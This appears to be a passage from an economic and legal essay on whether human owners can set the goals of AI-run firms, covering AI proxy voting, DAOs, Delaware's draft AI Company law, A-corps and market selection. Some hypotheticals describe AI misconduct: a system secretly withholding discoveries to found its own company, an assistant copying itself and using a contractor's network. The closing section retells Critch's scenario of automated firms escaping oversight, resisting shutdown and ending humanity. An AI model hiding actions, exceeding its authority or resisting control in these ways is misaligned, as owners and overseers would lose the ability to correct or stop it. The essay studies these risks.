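Fund managers have also begun to give the people whose money they invest a say in how shares are voted. Vanguard (2026) reports that 507,000 investors with $151 billion chose a voting policy in 2026, up from 82,000 with $9 billion a year earlier. They made up about 2.3% of the roughly 22 million investors Vanguard counted as eligible. Investors choose a general policy and do not vote on each proposal. By value, 38% of the choices in 2026 were for following each company's board, and 28% were for leaving the vote to the fund. Among investors under 30 with Vanguard accounts, 38% chose a policy that stresses environmental and social issues, compared with 16% of those aged 62 to 80. Investors who chose a policy therefore differed in their preferences, which a fund hides when it casts all its votes one way.

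Giving a standing instruction takes even less effort from a shareholder. In September 2025, the SEC's staff allowed the oil company ExxonMobil to offer retail shareholders an arrangement under which their shares are voted as the board recommends at every meeting until they cancel. Based on Morrison's turnout figures, if every retail shareholder of a company signed up, the board would start each vote with 29% of all the shares, and opponents would need about 77% of the institutions' votes to win.

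Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each investor in a fund an AI representative. It would learn the investor's views from questionnaires and interviews, then estimate the probability that they would support each proposal. The fund would add up these probabilities, weighted by how much each person had invested. Later versions might estimate how investors would vote if they had time to study the question. Fulay and colleagues suggest testing the system's predictions against real votes. They warn that it may represent some groups less accurately than others, and that investors who delegate everything may lose interest and eventually the ability to judge proposals.

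Such a representative would solve the problem of a vote being worth only three hundredths of a cent, because the investor would do the work once. In an automated firm, however, the firm's own AI would draft the board's proposals and the reports that justify them, and the investors' AI systems would read both and vote. EIN Presswire's review of the 2026 season already advises companies to consider how AI will interpret what they publish. If the firm and its investors used models from the same supplier, a shared blind spot could let a bad proposal reach the ballot and pass. Investors would need to know at least which model was voting for them.

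### Blockchain organisations

Some organisations already let their owners vote on operations that software carries out. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, people hold tokens that work much like shares. The business consists largely of smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain, for example to lend money or exchange currencies. Token holders vote on changes to the programs and on spending, with no management in between. *Future of Algorithmic Organization* (2024) counts more than 13,000 DAOs, with 11.1 million token holders and $24.5 billion in their treasuries.

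A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) comes close to meeting the conditions for owners to set a firm's goals. Its code carries out what the owners vote for, anyone can inspect that code, and a later vote can change it. Owners as a group have better control than shareholders do, but a few of them make the decisions. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues examined 48 large, active DAOs in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026). In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power. In the 36 that require holders to register before voting, an average of 21% of the eligible tokens were registered. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a study of more than 370 proposals at Compound and Uniswap, two of the best-known DAOs, which found that three to five voters could decide most results.

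Part of the concentration comes from rules that DAOs adopted to protect themselves. Anyone can buy tokens just before a vote and use them to raid the treasury. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks, ten of which worked this way. Some DAOs therefore require voters to lock up their tokens. None of these DAOs had suffered such an attack, but many holders did not want to lock up their tokens, so they handed them to intermediaries. The intermediaries lock up the tokens, cast the votes, pass on most of the income and give the holders a substitute token that they can sell at any time.

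| DAO | Longest lock-up | Intermediary | Its share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancer | 1 year | Aura | 65% |
| Angle | 4 years | StakeDAO | 57% |
| Curve | 4 years | Convex | 53% |
| Frax | 4 years | Convex | 46% |

These holders kept the residual claim and gave up control, much as shareholders did in Berle and Means's account. Berle and Means blamed this separation partly on managers who ran the proxy system, but it has recurred in organisations that have no managers. Removing a company's managers would therefore not by itself return control to its scattered owners.

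Others gained influence without a large stake of their own. In 2022 Binance, a currency exchange that holds tokens for its customers, registered to vote at Uniswap. It withdrew after a public outcry and called the registration a mistake. Whoever drafts a proposal also has an advantage. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) finds that votes systematically follow the author's own choice and vary with an option's position on the ballot. Pahari and colleagues found one DAO where tokens in the organisation's own treasury could be registered to vote. If an AI system managed such a treasury, it could vote on what its own instructions should be.

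AI agents already take part in these votes. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) lists several, including Governatooorr, an agent to which token holders can delegate their votes. *DAO-AI* (2025) tested an agent whose simulated votes matched the final result about 93% of the time. That figure means less if most proposals pass, because an agent that always voted yes would also score well. *Toward Web 4.0* points out that AI agents could raise turnout by making votes easier to understand, or concentrate power further if a few sophisticated agents dominated. No DAO yet caps the share of votes that AI agents may hold.

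DAOs are an imperfect comparison for an automated firm. A smart contract follows fixed rules, so a DAO's voters never face a system that interprets their wishes or fills gaps in its instructions. Many token holders also bought in only to speculate. Turnout was low even though anyone can read the code, an advantage that shareholders of an automated firm might lack.

### One person with all the votes

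Dual-class shares give some owners far more votes per share than others. Suppose a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one. If the founder owns a fraction x of all the shares, the founder's part of the votes is

10x / (10x + 1 − x),

which exceeds one half once x is above one eleventh, or about 9.1%. At 13% the founder has about 60% of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta is close to this, with roughly 13% of the shares and 61% of the votes.

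Such a founder has good reason to be informed, because the founder's vote always decides the outcome. No bidder or activist fund can win against the founder. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick (2010) studied American dual-class companies and found that they were worth more when insiders had a larger share of the income and less when insiders had a larger share of the votes. Other shareholders apparently expect a founder with many votes and a small stake to pursue goals at their expense.

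An automated company with dual-class shares would test the two older theories. Berle and Means's reasoning implies that the founder would set its goals. Galbraith's implies that the founder would approve whatever the system proposed, because holding 60% of the votes would not give the founder more time or a better understanding of the grain market. The models of formal and real authority suggest that much would depend on how closely the system's aims matched the founder's. In either case, the other shareholders would be nominal owners, receiving 87% of the income but unable to change what the firm does.

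Some companies limit a founder's extra voting power with a sunset clause, which turns the founder's shares into ordinary ones after a set number of years or when the founder dies or retires. In an automated firm, the other shareholders would then regain their voting power, but the AI system would already have spent years learning to serve the founder.

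## Whether the law requires a human owner

Company law does not require the holder of a company's votes to be a person. A company can own every share of another company, and a foundation, which has no owners, can control a business, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. Most legal systems do require a person somewhere in the structure, but that person may be the one a court can punish or order to pay, the one who receives the profit, or the one who sets the firm's goals. These can be different people. Suppose a baker leaves her shop to a trust that must spend the profit on the village school. The trustees are accountable, the pupils benefit, and the baker chose the goal before she died.

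### The people a corporation must have

Delaware's rules matter most in the United States, because 68% of the Fortune 500 had their legal home there in 2022, according to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a review by the law firm Fasken. Its corporation statute requires a board of one or more directors, each of them a natural person, meaning a human being. In the UK at least one director must be a natural person, so companies may fill the other seats. Parliament legislated in 2015 to stop most companies from serving as directors, but ministers had not brought the ban into force ten years later. The EU has no single rule. German law allows only natural persons on a company's management board, while France lets one company sit on another's board if it names an individual to represent it, who carries a director's liabilities.

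An automated firm could comply by keeping one or two people. A Delaware board may have a single member, and the statute lets others run the business under the board's direction.

Directors owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Delaware's judges have derived a duty of oversight from the duty of loyalty. Under *Caremark* (1996) and the cases that followed it, directors are liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued after a listeria outbreak caused by Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because, on the facts he alleged, the board had no committee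 for food safety and no regular way of hearing about it.

The sole director of an automated bakery chain would therefore need some way to hear about contaminated flour. She would probably meet the duty by setting up a reporting channel and reading the reports. She would not have to understand the automated system's decisions or have chosen the aims behind them. The test is good faith, and shareholders rarely win such cases. Delaware also lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty.

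The natural-person rule for directors ensures, within limits, that there is someone to sue. It also guarantees that one human has formal authority over the system's instructions, though she may know too little to use it. It does not ensure a human beneficiary, because the director need not own any shares.

### A company with no members

Other kinds of company can operate without human directors. The members of a limited liability company (LLC) own it, and they can run it themselves or appoint a manager, which may be another company. A contract called the operating agreement settles most other questions. Delaware lets that agreement remove the duties of care and loyalty, leaving only a basic obligation of good faith.

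In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that this freedom could put software in control of a legal person. Someone forms an LLC as its only member and signs an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides. She gives the company its assets and then resigns. The program owns nothing, because the company holds the bank account, the lease and the ovens, but nobody has the right to overrule the program's decisions.

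LLC statutes are written for companies with members, and Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, discusses whether a company can lawfully continue without any. A uniform statute that many states have copied gives a company 90 days without a member before it dissolves. The operating agreement cannot override dissolution for fraud, illegality or oppression, but having no members is not one of those grounds. On this reading, a founder can use the agreement to remove the 90-day limit. New York's version allows 180 days, or another period set in the agreement. Even so, Fagan considers it uncertain whether such a company is lawful after 90 days.

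Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, reply that courts would not read the statutes this way. Legislators were probably thinking of a sole owner who dies, and wanted to give the heirs time to step in. A legislature could also rule out Bayern's reading with one sentence. Bayern defended his argument in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). The question appears never to have reached a court. A founder might also try forming two LLCs that own each other, so that each always has a member. Delaware stops a corporation from voting its own shares, directly or through a subsidiary it controls, but that rule is in its corporation statute, which does not govern LLCs.

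Creditors of a memberless LLC could take the company's assets but would find no owner behind it. Nobody would have a claim to its profits, and the founder who chose its goals would have given up the power to change them.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's argument and treated it as a warning. He expected companies without human controllers to prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. He doubted that any one government could stop them, because software could control most kinds of company in most countries, companies can easily move their registration, and governments compete to attract them with lenient rules. Governments also often do not know who controls the companies they register.

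LoPucki's point about ignorance still holds. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that many American states do not require an LLC to disclose its owners, and that federal reporting rules currently exempt companies formed in the United States. His prediction about crime is more doubtful, because a criminal can already hide behind an anonymous company with a human controller, and removing the human helps only someone who wants the business to continue after nobody is left to arrest.

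### Laws against AI owners and managers

Several states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Idaho's 2022 statute denies it to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the natural environment. North Dakota excluded a similar list from its definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. The lists suggest that lawmakers were at least as concerned about personhood for natural features, such as rivers, as about personhood for software.

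These laws stop an AI system from holding title in its own name, but they still allow a company to hold title while an AI system makes the decisions, because the company is the legal person. Bayern's method does not require the program to be a legal person.

House Bill 469, which Thaddeus Claggett introduced in Ohio in 2025, would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as directors, officers or managers. Assets linked to an AI system would belong to the people or organisations responsible for it, and its owners or users would be liable for harm it caused. The bill would do more to establish ownership and liability than to ensure that a person sets the firm's goals, since a firm could appoint a manager who simply approved whatever the system proposed.

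Delaware has also kept AI out of some roles. A state law in force since 23 April 2026 prevents a nonhuman entity from holding a licence as a nurse or physician, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. But Delaware's officials have proposed the opposite for companies.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

In 2025 a legislative resolution gave Delaware's AI Commission until January 2026 to draft a law for testing AI agents in corporate governance, according to Delaware News. The law would create a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state relaxes some of its rules. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported in December that a subcommittee was still turning its ideas into a draft. The resulting text, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026 and has no sponsor or bill number.

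Delaware's Secretary of State and the chief executive of Norm Ai, a company that turns legal rules into software, presented the plan to the public in July in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). Norm Ai leads the partnership behind the plan, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the Secretary of State would run the scheme and the chief executive founded the firm building it. The state declined to tell reporters whether it was paying Norm Ai, according to WHYY's *Not putting brakes on*. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez note that Nay argued in a 2023 essay in *Science* that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company alone. The draft would explicitly permit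 this, subject to conditions.

An Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, would have an AI agent as its manager and exactly one owner, the member. The AI would run the business, make contracts for the company, and have to keep a signed record of everything it did. Under the draft, only the member may start a case to enforce the company's rights, although press reports describe the AI as able to file lawsuits.

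The member could change the company's stated purpose at any time, alter the AI's training and abilities, read any of the company's records, and dissolve the company. If the AI stopped working, the member would have 30 days to appoint another and would have to run the business in the meantime. These powers closely match the conditions for setting a firm's goals. Their main weakness is that the AI would write the records and would soon produce more of them than anyone could read. The member might also be able to sign away access to the records and the power to dissolve the company, because the draft omits both from its list of provisions that an operating agreement cannot override.

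The member would have to supply enough cash to make the company "adequately capitalized", a test that includes a minimum set by the Secretary of State. The member would also owe the company duties of loyalty and care. Managers usually owe such duties, and owners benefit from them.

Suppose an AIC with assets of $2 million delivers contaminated bread, and the victims win $5 million. If the company had enough capital when it made the bread, the member would not be liable simply as its owner. The member would be liable if it had used the company for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if it knew or should have known that the company was acting outside its stated purpose. Otherwise the victims would seem to get only the $2 million. But another clause requires the member to add money whenever the company needs it to stay adequately capitalised, meaning its assets exceed its debts, and lets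 creditors enforce that obligation. Read literally, this clause would make the member pay the missing $3 million. A court would have to decide whether to apply it literally, which would leave the member with little limited liability.

The draft is firmer about the AI's state of mind. It presumes that an AI agent knows whatever it can work out from its training and intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts, so a company could not easily defeat a claim by arguing that software has no intentions.

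Critics have focused on liability. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an* reports that James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, fears the form could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. Andrew Baker, a law professor, expects "an overly generous liability shield". Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the aim is to define who is liable, according to WHYY. Christopher Bruner, another law professor, told WHYY that the state has no overall plan for dealing with the harm such companies might cause.

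The person the draft requires need not be an owner. A member may be an individual or a Delaware company, partnership or trust, but only organisations could apply to join the trial, so no individual could directly own an AIC during it. The draft provides for a "member representative", a living person who acts for the member, and an applicant must also name an individual as its contact with the state. The draft does not expressly require applicants to identify their ultimate owners, though officials may ask for more information. Its firmest requirements are for a contact person and an organisation with money behind the company.

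The draft also blocks Bayern's method for AICs. An AIC must dissolve once it has no member, and no operating agreement can override that rule. One AIC also may not own another. The draft does not expressly rule out a loop in which an ordinary LLC owns an AIC that then buys the LLC, though officials could refuse to admit such an arrangement or order the AIC to dissolve.

If the law later allowed individuals to own AICs, an owner's death would end her membership, and the same rule would then require the company to sell its assets and distribute what was left. The bakery family would need to own its AIC through another company for the daughters to inherit a working business.

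The trial would be narrow. A committee of ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, would choose the participants, and each test would have to finish within 24 months. Participants would have to show that they could shut their AI agent down. An AIC could deal only with organisations, so it could supply bread to a hospital, whose patients would eat it, but could not sell bread to a passer-by.

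Fasken reports that by 30 November 2026 the bill was waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027. It needs three-fifths of each house because it imposes a tax, and it would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state would be irresponsible to ignore the idea, given how many companies form there. LoPucki had warned about this kind of competition for company registrations, although this state would require more information about a company's owner than many LLC laws do.

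### Owners on a register, keys with the AI

Arbel and colleagues begin with a different problem, that a court may be unable to tell which AI system did something. In their opening story, a household assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection, and the copies consult several other companies' systems. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of the systems had used a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the others accepts responsibility.

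Their solution is the "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. A public register would name the owners, and a sale would take effect only once the register recorded it. The company would act through a cryptographic key, a secret code that produces signatures others can check but cannot forge. The human owner would give the key to an AI manager when the company was set up.

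An AI with these "owner" permissions could spend the company's money as it liked, commit it to contracts and settle its lawsuits. It could also issue limited permissions to other systems. In the bakery chain, it might let each branch's agent order up to $500 of flour. A merchant would check the order's signature against the register, and an order for $600 would fail. Merchants would not need to know whether the same agent had ordered flour the day before.

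Under this design, the family would be the registered owners, but the AI would have the power to act for the company. Suppose the AI signed a five-year contract for frozen dough. An ordinary company can sometimes escape a contract by showing that the employee who signed it had no authority to do so. An A-corp could not, because the law would treat everything done with a valid key as the company's own act. Likewise, the AI manager would have no legal remedy if it gave full permissions to another system that then wasted the money.

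Owners would keep some power. Arbel and colleagues accept that an owner whose AI pursued other aims might take out the assets as dividends and close the company, or might let the AI spend some of the money on its own aims if the business was doing well. But if only actions signed with the company's key count as the company's, an owner would need a separate legal power to withdraw money against the key-holder's wishes. Closing the company would also be a drastic way to correct an ordinary business decision.

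The proposal predicts that the company would generally pursue the goals of its senior AI managers. Any AI system needs money and computing power to achieve its aims, so an AI manager would give broad permissions only to systems it trusted to share those aims. Companies whose managers chose badly would run out of money. The survivors would have coherent goals, and the law could deter them from wrongdoing by threatening their assets, whether or not their owners shared those goals. Owners would set the goals only if they had chosen the right manager at the start or could still replace it.

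An A-corp would secure an identifiable owner and a beneficiary more reliably than an LLC does. Accountability would be weaker, because owners would normally lose no more than their stake. They could lose more if they left the company short of capital, directed the wrongdoing themselves or negligently created a harmful system. Arbel and colleagues are open to stricter liability if it proves necessary. They also think the law should eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to act through registered A-corps, because some people, such as a pedestrian hit by an automated van, have no chance to check an agent's credentials beforehand.

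### When nobody can find the owner

Registers help only if people use them. Fagan considers an automated newsletter that gathers articles, emails them to subscribers and collects payments. If the record of who owns it were lost, the newsletter would continue as before, but the tax authorities would not know whom to tax. It could then charge less than its taxed competitors. To keep $8 per customer after a 20% tax on profit, a service has to charge $10 above its costs, while an untaxed rival can charge $8 above its costs. Some owners might therefore conceal their ownership.

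When a system's creator can be traced, Fagan would apply the old doctrine of accession, which gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is closely connected to, so a cow's owner also owns its calf. In his hypothetical, a company called Parent builds an AI system to find gaps between existing patents and tells it to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, the system withholds some discoveries and sets up its own company, Orphan, which uses them to sell medical software. Existing law probably would not let the system form such a company, but if it could, Fagan would give Orphan to Parent, because Orphan could not exist without what Parent had built. He would also hold Parent liable for what the system did.

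Accession ensures that someone benefits and that someone can be sued. But Parent had set only one goal, profit, and would not have known about the medical software until after it was on sale. The bakery family would also own any business its system started, including one the family would never have approved.

If nobody can trace a system's creator, Fagan bases ownership on where the software runs. If it is on a server that one person or company uses exclusively, that user becomes the owner. If it is on a large cloud provider's machines, ownership goes to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody of the system. Governments or charities could pay bounties for systems that were not worth the cost of capturing. This would put the systems back on the tax rolls, and the new owners would have a reason to maintain them.

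Of all these rules, first possession ties title most closely to control, because someone who has broken the encryption can probably read the system's records and change its instructions. But it could also reward the wrong people. If the family's records were lost while the system kept running the twelve bakeries, a rival flour merchant who broke into it could become their owner. The law would need to specify how hard the merchant must look for the family first, because the merchant would benefit from not finding it.

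## How much choice of goals competition leaves to owners

Even if the bakery family has clear legal title, an AI system that does exactly what the family asks, and an inspector who confirms this every year, competition could leave only one goal that keeps the bakeries open. If every chain that bakes on the premises from county grain goes bankrupt, the family's control over the system only lets it choose between selling cheaper bread and closing.

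### Which firms survive

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. Someone who knew which road that was could predict where people would still be driving a day later without knowing their plans. In the same way, an economist might predict what the surviving bakeries will be doing without asking their owners.

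To pass Alchian's test, a firm needs only to make some profit, not the most it could, and to do well against the rivals it actually has. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. Bakeries run by people waste flour, misjudge demand and keep bad suppliers out of habit, so an owner with an expensive goal can still compete with them. If AI systems removed most of that waste from every rival, the same goal would be harder to afford.

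### Paying for a goal out of profit

Gary Becker explained in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) how owners can indulge a preference at the expense of profit. An employer prejudiced against black workers, for example, passes over people who would do the same work for less. Owners can pursue admirable goals in the same way if they accept a lower income. Becker also expected firms with less prejudiced owners to have lower costs, and therefore to gain ground in competitive industries.

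Suppose competition holds the price of a batch of loaves at 100. The family's chain and its rivals each spend 95 per batch on flour, rent, power and computing, and the remaining 5 is a 10% return on the 50 of capital behind each batch. An owner content with a 4% return needs only 2 of that 5, leaving 3 per batch to spend on county grain.

This choice slows the family's growth. If both firms expand only by reinvesting their returns, the rival grows by 10% a year and the family's chain by 4%. After 30 years the rival is about 17 times its original size and the family's chain about three times, which leaves the chain roughly a fifth as big as its rival. It has still grown, and it still makes the bread the family wants to make. The danger is that the rival's size may lower its costs. If that eventually pushed the price down to 98, the family could no longer both keep its grain and earn its 4%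 return. With the grain, it would only break even.

Outside money would not help much, because investors who can get 10% elsewhere will want 5 a year on the capital behind each new batch, and a batch made with county grain leaves only 2. The family would have to make up the other 3 from its own returns, find investors who also care about county farmers, or use cheaper grain in the new branches.

This example overstates the family's disadvantage because it assumes that the rival's owners reinvest their entire return. If they spend half of it on houses and holidays, their firm grows by 5% a year, and after 30 years the family's chain is three-quarters of its size. The family is spending on grain much of what the other owners spend on themselves. A goal that cost only 0.2 per batch would hardly slow the family's firm, leaving the chain at about 90% of its rival's size after 30 years even if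 the rival reinvested everything.

An owner with lower costs than its rivals can spend money on its own goals without shrinking relative to them. If the family spends 91 per batch where others spend 95, perhaps because it has better sites, it can put the other 4 into its goals, still earn the usual 10% and grow as fast as its rivals. As Becker's reasoning implies, the goals still cost the family 4 per batch, since it could have kept the money. But rivals cannot force it to stop until they match its costs, which might happen sooner in an automated industry. A good corner site is hard to copy, whereas a chain that owed its advantage to better software could lose it when its supplier sold the same model to everyone.

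### When the most profitable firms fail

Economists later used Alchian's argument to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit, although he had been careful not to claim that much. Blume and Easley (2007) explain in *Market Competition and Selection* that, among firms that reinvest their earnings, those that maximise profit come to dominate if prices are fixed and all firms have the same technology. If prices depend on which firms hold the capital, market selection may never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

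Dutta and Radner (1999) show in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* that a firm that maximises profit, defined as the present value of what it pays out to investors, is certain to fail eventually. Its owner keeps a reserve up to a certain level and pays out everything above it, because beyond that point another dollar inside the firm is worth less than a dollar in hand. A bad run will sooner or later exhaust this limited reserve.

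Suppose a firm starts with capital of 50 and earns 5 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 15, however large it becomes. If it pays out everything above 50, it lasts about 27 years on average. If instead it pays out 3 a year and keeps the rest, it has about a 59% chance of never failing. Its owners receive less, but it is likely to outlast the firm that pays out more.

Firms that maximise profit have no guarantee of outliving firms whose owners have unusual goals, which gives those owners some hope. The outlook is less encouraging for owners in general, because the firms that last are the ones that hold money back, and owners don't benefit from that money until the firm pays it out or uses it for something they want. Blume and Easley report a similar result for investors. An investor who judges the odds correctly and saves at least as large a share as anyone else can end up with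 all the wealth, while sensible investors who prefer to spend more may be left with almost none.

In the bakery example, too, the most dangerous rival was the one whose owners took no money out. Human owners rarely do that for 30 years, because they want to live on the money. But a firm whose owners held legal title and could not make it pay a dividend might pay them nothing indefinitely. If some owners lost control of their firms in this way, it would be harder for the others to pursue goals of their own.

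Dutta and Radner find one case in which the market does select firms that maximise profit. If anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, investors would fund only those firms. Any delay in copying lets other firms raise money and survive. Automation may shorten the delay, since a firm can copy software in minutes, but a new bakery still needs an oven, a lease and customers.

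### Goals inside the firm and goals outside it

An owner who wants to help the village school could have the bakeries sell it cheap bread, or could let the bakeries earn as much as they can and then donate money to the school herself. Donating is often better, and an old result in economics helps to explain why.

Irving Fisher showed in *The Theory of Interest* (1930) that owners with different tastes can agree on what their firm should do. Suppose two sisters each own half of a firm, and one wants to spend her money now while the other prefers to save. A new oven costs 100 and will bring in 121 next year, and anyone can borrow or lend at 10%. Both sisters should want the oven, because the 121 is worth 110 today, and the one who wants to spend now can borrow against her half. The firm can therefore maximise its value regardless of how patient its owners are, and they can arrange their spending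 separately. This result, called the Fisher separation theorem, depends on owners being able to borrow and lend at the same rate.

Milton Friedman argued in the *New York Times Magazine* in 1970 that executives should run a company as its owners wish, which will generally mean making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. Owners could then spend their own money on the causes they choose.

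In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) accept that shareholders can give to charity themselves instead of through the company, but they don't extend this to harm that the company does while making money. Suppose a company can prevent $120 of pollution damage by spending $100. If it pays its shareholders the $100 instead, they may be unable to undo the damage for that price. Their example is Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. Shareholders who dislike this could spend the profit on gun control, but it might be cheaper for Walmart not to sell the magazines.

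Their model shows when an owner would choose the cleaner method. Let λ, between 0 and 1, be the weight she gives to harm her company does to other people. She prefers the clean method if

λ > (extra profit from the dirty method) / (harm it does).

Suppose oil-fired ovens would earn the bakeries 3 more a year than electric ones but do 6 of damage to the neighbours. An owner chooses electric ovens if she gives the neighbours' losses more than half the weight of her own. If the damage were only 3, electric ovens would be like a gift to charity, because they would cost the owners exactly what the neighbours gained, and no owner in the model would want the company to make the gift for her. Small shareholders must care more about others to choose electric ovens in this model than in the later one by Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, because here each feels responsible only for a share of the harm proportional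 to her shareholding.

Some owners ask companies for more than money. In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales note a dramatic rise in shareholder pressure over environmental and social issues, including demands that may lower a company's market value. They also concede, in their 2017 paper, that managers could use ethical aims as cover for serving themselves. An AI system could likewise use ethical aims as cover for its own.

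How much control an owner needs depends on whether the goal can be met by spending the firm's profits or only by changing how the firm operates. A family that wants to fund a school needs only the residual claim and a firm that pays out what it earns, so even nominal owners can pursue such goals while the dividends arrive. But a family that wants bread baked on the premises has to control how the firm operates. The family could have sent dividends from a frozen-dough business to county farmers, but it could not have used them to buy back the bakeries it wanted.

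Pursuing a goal through the firm's spending also leaves the owner more exposed in a bad year than donating the profits. Suppose a price war pushes the price of a batch down to 96. A rival that spends 95 still earns 1. The family spends 98, including an extra 3 for county grain, and loses 2 on every batch. If it had been giving the 3 to the school instead, it could have stopped for a year and earned 1 like the rival. However, customers may pay extra for local grain, but are unlikely to pay extra just because the owner supports a school.

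### Firms that belong to foundations

Some owners have pursued ends other than their own income for more than a century. In Denmark, foundations control many of the biggest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. A foundation's charter usually requires it to look after the company and give money to good causes, and its board has no shareholders to satisfy. The economist Steen Thomsen estimated in the 1990s that foundations owned about a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies.

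Competition has not eliminated foundation-owned firms. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) reported that earlier studies had found these firms, on average, at least as profitable as companies with ordinary investors. Thomsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that Danish foundation-owned firms borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. The low borrowing and long lives fit Dutta and Radner's model, in which firms with larger reserves are better able to survive bad periods.

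But founders tend to hand foundations companies that are already doing well, and companies that fail early never get a foundation as owner. Long survival is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some firms can last by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, though the game involves no skill. Competition is also weaker in some markets than in others. Patents protect Novo Nordisk's new drugs from direct copies, so it has had the kind of advantage that lets an owner spend freely without falling behind competitors.

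Foundations also use much of their freedom outside the company. The Carlsberg Foundation pays for scientific research, while the brewery sells beer in much the same way as other brewers. There is some evidence that foundation-owned firms themselves behave differently. *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour* (Børsting and Thomsen, 2017) found that Danish companies owned by foundations paid their employees better and kept them longer. The foundations may have chosen this as a goal, or it may simply be a good way to run a business.

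Carlsberg also shows how an owner can raise outside capital without giving up control. Until 2007 the foundation's charter required it to hold a majority of the company's shares, which limited how much Carlsberg could raise by issuing new ones. The foundation then changed the rule to require only a majority of the votes, and the next year Carlsberg sold new shares to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The foundation accepted a smaller share of the profit in return for control of a larger company.

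Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and found that they performed better when there was more separation between the foundation and the company's managers. This may be the most useful finding for automated firms, because it suggests that an owner can stay out of daily business and still have a company that lasts. But those companies had human managers, whom the foundation's board could ask about the business.

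### The production web

AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined how owners across a whole economy might lose the ability to set their companies' goals in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, software that helps managers run companies works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Within a few years, mostly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing are trading with one another so smoothly that they no longer need anyone else's products. Critch calls this group the "production web".

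Goods become cheap and plentiful, so few people complain. The companies stop using banks because human-run payments are too slow, and auditors lose the paper trail. Each company aims roughly to maximise production in its industry, but its exact aim is encoded in a large network of parameters that developers tuned during the early boom and that nobody can interpret. The boards become unsure whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people are certain that something is wrong, the companies are too well defended and too much a part of daily life for anyone to stop them. They eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

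Critch tells the story in several versions. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, the banks automate too, and countries that regulate strictly have to relax their rules or fall behind. The outcome is the same in each, so he concludes that the cause lies more in the pressure to produce than in any particular company or system. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person comes back, and it doesn't matter much who is in front.

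Competition does not drive every step, however.

| Step in the story | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Companies hand management to software | Competition, because slower companies lose business |
| Nobody knows what the software is really aiming at | Owners' ignorance |
| Companies trade directly with one another and bypass the banks | Competition for speed, which then adds to owners' ignorance |
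| Boards cannot tell whether their company serves people | Owners' ignorance |
| Nobody can shut the companies down | People's dependence on them, and their defences |

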